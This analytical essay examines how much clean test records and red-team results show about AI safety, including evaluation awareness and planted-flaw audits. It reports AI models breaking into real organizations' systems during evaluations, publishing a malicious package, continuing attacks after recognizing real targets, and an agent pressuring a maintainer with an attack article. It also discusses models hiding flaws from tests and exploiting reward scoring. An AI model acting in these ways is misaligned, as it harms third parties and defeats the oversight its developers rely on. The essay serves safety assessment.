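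Tests of this kind are more conclusive when a model fails. FAR.AI built a minimum standard from defenses that several companies already use. Its technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that failing the standard shows a model's safeguards are not state of the art, though passing does not guarantee that the model is secure. If a model's safeguards can be broken for $58, a buyer can reject it without knowing about its untested weaknesses.

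### The case for using such records

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Some published examples rely on red teaming without assuming that the safeguard is unbreakable. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) aims to show that the expected harm from an AI assistant stays below a chosen threshold. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team then tries to get the assistant to answer them, and the developer plots how many requests each member gets answered against the time spent. The developer adjusts these curves for measures tested separately, such as banning accounts, and extrapolates the trend.

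This is a sound use of expert hours, because the curves record partial successes and how quickly they accumulate. The weakest step is extending the trend, particularly to attackers who would work longer or with more skill than anyone on the team. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests giving red teams extra advantages to compensate for the greater effort a real attacker might make, and keeping them separate from the people who built the safeguards so that the two groups do not share blind spots. It acknowledges that researchers can measure how hard a dangerous capability is to reach but still need to work out how that difficulty relates to overall risk.

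As an illustration, Sharma and colleagues estimated an attacker's chance of getting detailed answers on every step of making a weapon. They assumed a 60% chance at each step, in line with their most successful tester, and treated the steps as independent. The chance of getting all the answers would then be about 0.6% for 10 steps and about 0.004% for 20. But a jailbreak that works on one question often works on others, and an attacker who fails at one step can try again, so the real chance could be much higher.

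AISI makes a more modest case for safeguards that can be broken. It expects other developers to reach the same capabilities later and more cheaply, often without strong safeguards. Defenses on the most capable systems can delay when dangerous help becomes cheap and widely available, which gives governments time to prepare. A safeguard that holds for 3,000 hours may be good enough for that. But the delay also depends on the safeguards of every comparable system, since an attacker who cannot break Claude Fable 5 can use a model that can be broken for $58.

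### How far the comparison with cryptography goes

Carlini has broken many defenses and doubts that the field is mature enough for people to trust its defenses the way they trust ciphers. In a talk, Carlini (2019) claimed, "We are crypto pre-Shannon", meaning that research on AI defenses was about where cryptography had been before Shannon's work in the 1940s. He also compared what different fields count as failure, a comparison he credited to David Evans. Cryptographers aim to keep an attack's probability of success at 2^−128, and consider a design broken if it rises to 2^−127. In machine learning, researchers might accept a defense that stops half of all attacks and call it broken only when every attack succeeds.

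Three years later, Carlini (2022) made the comparison again. He said AES was "basically perfect" within six years, whereas machine learning researchers were still publishing defenses that undergraduates could break. He added that the field had obviously made some progress. Schneier (2023), in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, is more hopeful. He also noted that defenses were broken soon after publication, but recalled that the same had happened in cryptography in the 1990s, before researchers understood attack and defense better and the science settled down.

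The rise from 10 minutes to seven hours somewhat supports Schneier's view. But a cipher's designers can add rounds if they accept a slower cipher, while a company that makes a classifier stricter will usually also block more legitimate users. Anthropic could not sell its prototype because it refused 44% of traffic. The final version that Cunningham and colleagues describe refused only 0.05% of traffic in a month-long trial, so better designs can reduce this problem.

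Even a large improvement would leave safeguards far from cryptographic strength. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense should not count as truly secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can defeat it in a day. An attacker who can search about a million (2^20) times longer than expected still has almost no chance of finding an AES-128 key by trial. But if a safeguard lasted 3,000 hours in a test, that result gives almost no information about whether it would withstand ten times as much effort.

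## When the AI system itself may hide the flaw

A jailbreak requires an outsider who wants harmful help, but a model could also do serious harm that nobody asked for, such as breaking into other people's computers or sabotaging research it is supposed to assist. The fact that nobody has seen a particular system do such a thing offers some reassurance, but less than an unbroken record offers for a cipher, because a capable model may recognize a test and behave well until the test is over.

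Here, a system is flawed if it would do serious harm in some situation that will arise in use. The prior q is the chance that the system is flawed, and d is the chance that testing and monitoring would have exposed the flaw by now.

### Why more tests may not help

Suppose a flawed system misbehaves in one test out of 100. A hundred tests have a 63% chance of exposing it, and a thousand almost certainly will. But if the system recognizes every test and behaves well each time, d is zero for any number of tests.

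An assessor doesn't know in advance whether a flawed system would conceal its flaw in this way. If the probability that it would is c, d can't exceed 1 − c, however long the testing goes on. The table gives the probability that a system is flawed after it has passed every test, starting from a 10% prior.

| Chance that a flawed system conceals (c) | 100 tests | 1,000 tests | 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
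| 0% | 3.9% | under 0.001% | effectively zero |
| 50% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A flaw is much easier to find if the system recognizes most tests than if it recognizes all of them. If it fails to recognize one test in ten, at random, the flaw shows in one test per 1,000 instead of one per 100, and running ten times as many tests makes up the difference. But its failures may not be random. For example, it may recognize every scenario that features an invented company and none built from real office records. Adding more scenarios with invented companies would then be useless, while a few dozen built from real records might expose the flaw.

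### When a clean record counts against a system

The formula used for ciphers assumes that a sound design always has a clean record, which is true because nobody can break a sound cipher. A sound AI system can still have blemishes. It may misread an instruction, or an automated monitor may raise a false alarm. If a flawed system stays clean with probability a and a sound one with probability b, the formula becomes

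probability that a clean system is flawed = qa / (qa + (1 − q)b)

Suppose the prior probability of a flaw is 10%, sound systems keep a clean record 90% of the time, and flawed systems always keep one because they always conceal the flaw. The probability of a flaw given a clean record is then 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.81), or about 11%, which is slightly higher than it was before testing.

That example is an extreme case of concealment. If only half of flawed systems conceal their flaws and testers catch all the others, a is 0.5 and the probability falls to 5.8%. A clean record is evidence against a system only when a is greater than b, which here would require more than 90% of flawed systems to conceal their flaws.

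In the extreme case, where a concealing system never fails a test, a single failure would show that a system isn't concealing a flaw. That inference is unreliable in practice, because a system able to fake good behavior might also fake a harmless mistake. But if sound systems sometimes fail a test and a new model never does, testers have a reason to check whether the model recognized the test.

### Evidence that models recognize tests

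Evaluation awareness is an AI system's recognition that it is being tested. In 2025, Apollo Research, an outside organization that tests models for deception, found low deception rates in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo could not rule out that the model's low rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness", according to Fortune (2025).

In preliminary tests of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo found no serious misbehavior, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo did not believe it could learn much about the model's alignment (whether its aims and conduct match what its developers intend) without substantial further experiments, according to a statement quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*. In effect, Apollo judged its own d too low for the clean result to count as evidence.

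Anthropic now publishes a measure of evaluation awareness. An AI investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice. According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), 32% of transcripts scored 6 or more for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

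The 43% figure may include harmless choices, such as working more carefully, so it does not mean that Mythos 5.2 hid bad behavior in 43% of its tests. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behavior. That is a serious omission, because an assessor needs the size of the effect to estimate d. A developer could estimate the effect by running the same scenarios with and without obvious signs of a test, or by suppressing the internal signals of awareness and seeing what changes.

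Which tests the model recognizes also matters more than what share it recognizes. If awareness of being tested hid a flaw in a random 43% of several thousand scenarios, testers would still have plenty of chances to see it in the other 57%. It would be much worse if the model mainly recognized scenarios that offered an opportunity for serious harm. Those may well be the easiest to recognize, since few ordinary users give a model the means to sabotage a laboratory.

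Believing it is being tested can make a model behave worse as well as better. In one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 had access to the real internet by mistake. It noted early on that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, and published the package. A model that behaves badly because it believes nothing is at stake will look more dangerous in tests than it is in ordinary use.

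### Incidents that came to light months later

That test was one of three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026. In each, a Claude model had the task of breaking into an invented company's computers to find a hidden piece of text. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open. As Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes, three models broke into the systems of three real organizations:

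- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the invented one, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, it eventually recognized that the target was real but did not stop.
- The package that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
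- An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The earliest of these incidents took place in April. Anthropic started looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and reached the company Hugging Face. By the next day Anthropic had identified all three incidents. It managed to contact two of the affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything. The evidence had been in Anthropic's own logs for up to three months, so in June there was no known case of Claude breaking into a real company only because nobody had looked.

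A casual review would probably have missed the incidents, which involved 6 of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed. Someone who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of picking at least one of the six. They would have had to read about 15,000 for an even chance.

OpenAI took longer to discover a breach in Australia. On 18 June, one of its models accessed non-public statistics held by Medicare, the national health insurance system, while looking for answers during an evaluation. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, in The Straits Times, reports that OpenAI learned of this in August, while reviewing training incidents after the Hugging Face attack, and emailed the government on 10 September. OpenAI said that the model had accessed no personal health records.

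| Incident | Happened | Developer found it | Developer told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models in three organizations' systems | from April | 24 July | 27 July, with one organization still not reached by 30 July |
| OpenAI model in the Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September |

Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, and it was spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for more. While such a search continues, the number of known incidents is only a lower limit on the total.

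People notice some kinds of harm immediately. Anthropic (2026), in a post on its alignment research blog, describes how a volunteer maintainer of a widely used programming library rejected code from an AI agent. The agent then published an article attacking him, to pressure him into accepting the code. The victim of such an article can read it, but copying a database often leaves no sign that its owner would see.

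These incidents are not examples of concealment. The models' written reasoning was in the transcripts, and Anthropic saw no sign that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it also blamed two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. Finding this behavior took up to three months even though the models made no effort to hide it, so a model that did hide its behavior could presumably go undetected for longer.

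A safeguard can also be missing without anyone noticing. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic had overlooked an eleven-month gap in its classifiers and, after disclosing it, revised an earlier risk rating for chemical and biological weapons. A clean record from those months is weaker evidence about the classifiers than it seemed, because some of the traffic never passed through them.

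Detection has improved since the summer. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this let the company alert the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said that his company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" for breaches of Australian government sites and found none. That is far better evidence than not knowing of any, but its strength depends on how many breaches the search would miss. Anthropic could measure this by adding transcripts of known breaches to the set and counting how many the search finds.

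### No catastrophe so far

Years without a catastrophe are even weaker evidence than a clean test record. A flawed system could have caused a catastrophe by now only if it had the ability and an opportunity, and everyone in a position to stop it failed. Suppose a flawed system had only a 5% chance of meeting all these conditions so far. Then d is 0.05, and the absence of a catastrophe lowers a 10% prior to 9.5%.

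The years without an attack also cover different systems. The rule of three and Littlewood and Strigini's formula both assume that the system being tested stays the same, but developers replace their leading models every few months. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, argues that capabilities are improving faster than alignment techniques, so the true risk keeps rising until it materializes, and "no big disaster yet" offsets the rise only modestly. He measures neither trend, so his claim that risk is rising is a judgment. Even without that claim, the lack of a disaster is weak evidence, because the record of a model that could not have caused one in 2024 provides almost no information about a model that could in 2027.

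Small incidents are more useful, much as attacks on shortened ciphers are. If many systems were seriously flawed and did not conceal it, minor harm should appear well before major harm. Minor harm did appear in 2026, and it revealed a specific weakness: models kept attacking after they had evidence that their targets were real. Anthropic plans to publish more such findings, and in a September follow-up on the cybersecurity incidents it promised a regular process with clear criteria for what it reports and when. This would make an absence of reported incidents more informative, provided the criteria don't exclude embarrassing ones.

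### Planting flaws to measure d

Bernstein calculated d for ciphers from past failures, but nobody can do the same for AI audits, because the count would leave out any flaw that a system has concealed. Auditors can instead train a model to have a hidden flaw, give the model to a team that does not know what the flaw is, and see whether the team finds it.

Software engineers have long used a similar method. If testers find 30 of 40 bugs planted in a program, they have presumably found about three-quarters of the natural ones. That conclusion holds only if planted and natural bugs are equally easy to find.

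In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators could find a language model's hidden objective. They trained the model to exploit errors in the automatic scoring used to train models, so that it aimed for high scores even when this did not help the user. Four teams then investigated it without knowing its objective. The three teams that found it could question the model and inspect its internals and training data, while the fourth could only send it questions and read its answers.

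Three successes in four suggest a d of 0.75. If a system had even odds of being flawed before such an audit, passing would lower the chance to 20%. But with only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for d runs from 0.19 to 0.99, so the chance that the system is flawed could be anywhere from 45% to less than 1%.

Pooling the teams is also misleading because their access differed greatly. All three teams with full access succeeded, which gives an interval for d that starts at 29%. The one team that could only ask questions failed, which is compatible with a d of up to 97.5%. Outside evaluators who have only the ordinary interface should not use a d of 0.75 taken from teams that could search the training data.

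Larger trials would narrow these ranges. To show with 95% confidence that d is at least 0.9, auditors would have to find all 29 of 29 independently planted flaws. For 0.99, they would have to find all 299 of 299. Trials of these sizes are feasible only if AI systems do much of the auditing. The flaws must also differ, because finding the same one 29 times is little more evidence than finding it once.

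Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones because deliberate training leaves traces. Someone had to write the material that taught the model its hidden objective, and an auditor with access to the data can look for it. No such material exists for a flaw that arises by accident in ordinary training. Auditors in a trial also have good reason to expect a flaw, whereas auditors of a commercial model do not know when to stop looking.

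But planted flaws could also be harder to find than accidental ones, which may be crude and obvious, because their designers are trying to fool the auditors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that models the company deliberately trained to misbehave broadly did so in unsubtle ways, so similar behavior in its real models would probably have been noticed. The report concludes only that such hidden misalignment is "somewhat unlikely", which is weaker than the "unlikely" it concludes from experience with earlier models. This caution is justified, because testing auditors on a model trained to misbehave openly shows little about how well they would do against one that hides its misbehavior.

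### Forecasting rare failures

A flaw can also stay hidden just because it is rare. A developer may test a model on thousands of requests and then release it to users who send billions. By the rule of three, 1,000 tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 3 in 1,000, which would mean millions of failures over billions of requests.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a request it refuses today may succeed once in a million tries. They call a request's chance of succeeding its elicitation probability. Most of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities, and the maximum rises as people send more requests.

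The increase follows a pattern. For example, suppose the most dangerous of 100 requests has an elicitation probability of 10^−6, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has one of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in requests, the most dangerous of 10,000 will succeed about once in 460 tries, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about once in 60. The developer can predict this before seeing any failures.

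The method gives a request with elicitation probability p the score −log(−log p). The highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. Jones and colleagues base this linear relationship on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

The method was tested on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each, and the method used as few as 100 of them to forecast how dangerous the worst of up to 90,000 requests would be. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method. This is an advantage because forecasts that are too low make a model look safer than it is, which is the more dangerous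 kind of error. Even so, a factor of ten is a wide margin, and each forecast depends on only ten requests, so an unlucky sample can make it inaccurate.

The method assumes that test requests and requests in use come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that using data from a trial release only partly solves this, since people's requests change over time. A model that hides the flaw violates the assumption completely. If it detects the test, all its elicitation probabilities are low during the test, and the forecast extrapolates from data unrelated to its behavior in use. The method therefore handles the problem of scale well but offers no protection against concealment.

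### Can a model hide a flaw consistently?

The best reply to the worry that a clean record is worthless is that concealment is difficult, because a system hiding a flaw has to pass every test. If it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of slipping on each test, it has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 tests without a slip and less than a 0.01% chance of getting through 10,000. Anthropic's automated audits cover thousands of scenarios, so an occasional slip would probably show up, as long as the judge recognized it.

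The July incidents give some reason to doubt that current models can reliably tell tests from reality. Mythos 5 treated the real internet as a simulation because of the date. But its instructions had misled it, and the same mistake would not expose a system that hides a flaw by behaving well in tests. Such a system would also behave well if it mistook reality for a test. It would reveal the flaw only if it mistook a test for reality.

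A developer may also argue that a model is too weak to deceive its testers. One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 is that the model could not have undermined its own alignment assessment, partly because it has limited reliability on complex tasks. This argument can be very strong for a weak model. If a model cannot carry out a ten-step plan without losing track, it is unlikely to keep up a pretense across thousands of conversations. But the argument weakens as models become more capable, so developers cannot rely on it for long.

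It also requires a way to measure the ability to deceive, and a model that can deceive might hide that ability too. In a blog post for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, the writer calls existing tests of covert ability weak because models probably recognize them, the testers may not have drawn out the models' full ability, and a model might underperform on purpose. The writer adds that METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, broadly agrees with the companies that current assessments are reliable, though with more uncertainty, so people who know the tests well disagree about them.

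A tool that reads a model's internal states could resolve some of this uncertainty, because good behavior alone would not hide a flaw from it. In the first table's case where half of all flawed systems conceal, the chance that a system is flawed remains 5.3% after any number of clean tests. If an internal check would expose half of the concealing systems and finds nothing, the chance falls to 2.7%. That detection rate is invented, however, and measuring the real one would again require planted flaws. Current tools can produce scores for evaluation awareness, but those scores don't prove that the tools would find a hidden aim.

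### What the "low" rating for Claude Opus 5.5 rests on

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. The summary of the model's *System Card* (2026) says that the overall assessment "remains" low, as set out in the August Risk Report, and does not derive this rating from new tests.

That report mainly concerns two earlier models, Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2, and covers the period up to mid-July. Applying it to Opus 5.5 assumes that the newer model resembles them closely enough. That is plausible because the same company trained all three with related methods, but Opus 5.5 matches or exceeds the newer Mythos 5.1 on many evaluations. The Risk Report lists among its limitations that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

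Its argument has eight claims and depends mostly on two of them. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. The third claim is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behavior broadly. Anthropic claims only that it would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist. The rating therefore depends heavily on the fact that nobody has observed such misalignment, and on an argument that the models could not have hidden it. In the terms used for ciphers, this is a claim that d is high.

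Anthropic's change to its rating fits that reading. The company identified the three breaches on 24 July. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated the same day, relied on a "very low" rating for an earlier model and reported no new concerning alignment properties. By 1 September, the rating had become "low" in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incident disclosures. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company thought its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'".

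Raising the rating was reasonable. A developer that discovers it missed something for three months should lower its estimate of d for every clean record from that period, even if the incidents were not catastrophic. But "low" and "very low" are not numbers, and no one outside the company can check whether the increase was large enough.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model achieved the best scores to date on the company's automated behavioral audit. Anthropic had extended its alignment testing to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, though it acknowledged that the testing "still has limits". New kinds of scenario are the right response to a model that may recognize the old ones. But awareness of being tested shaped a real choice by Opus 5.5 in 36% of audit transcripts, so its good scores are hard to interpret without an estimate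 of what that awareness changed.

The Risk Report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. The review may catch mistakes in the reasoning, but it is not independent evidence that Claude models hide nothing.

Outside testing did not fill the gap. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for 10 business days and examined whether it was dramatically speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR states in its summary that it does not attempt to assess the model's alignment. Someone who knows only that independent experts tested Opus 5.5 before its release could easily mistake that testing for a search for hidden flaws.
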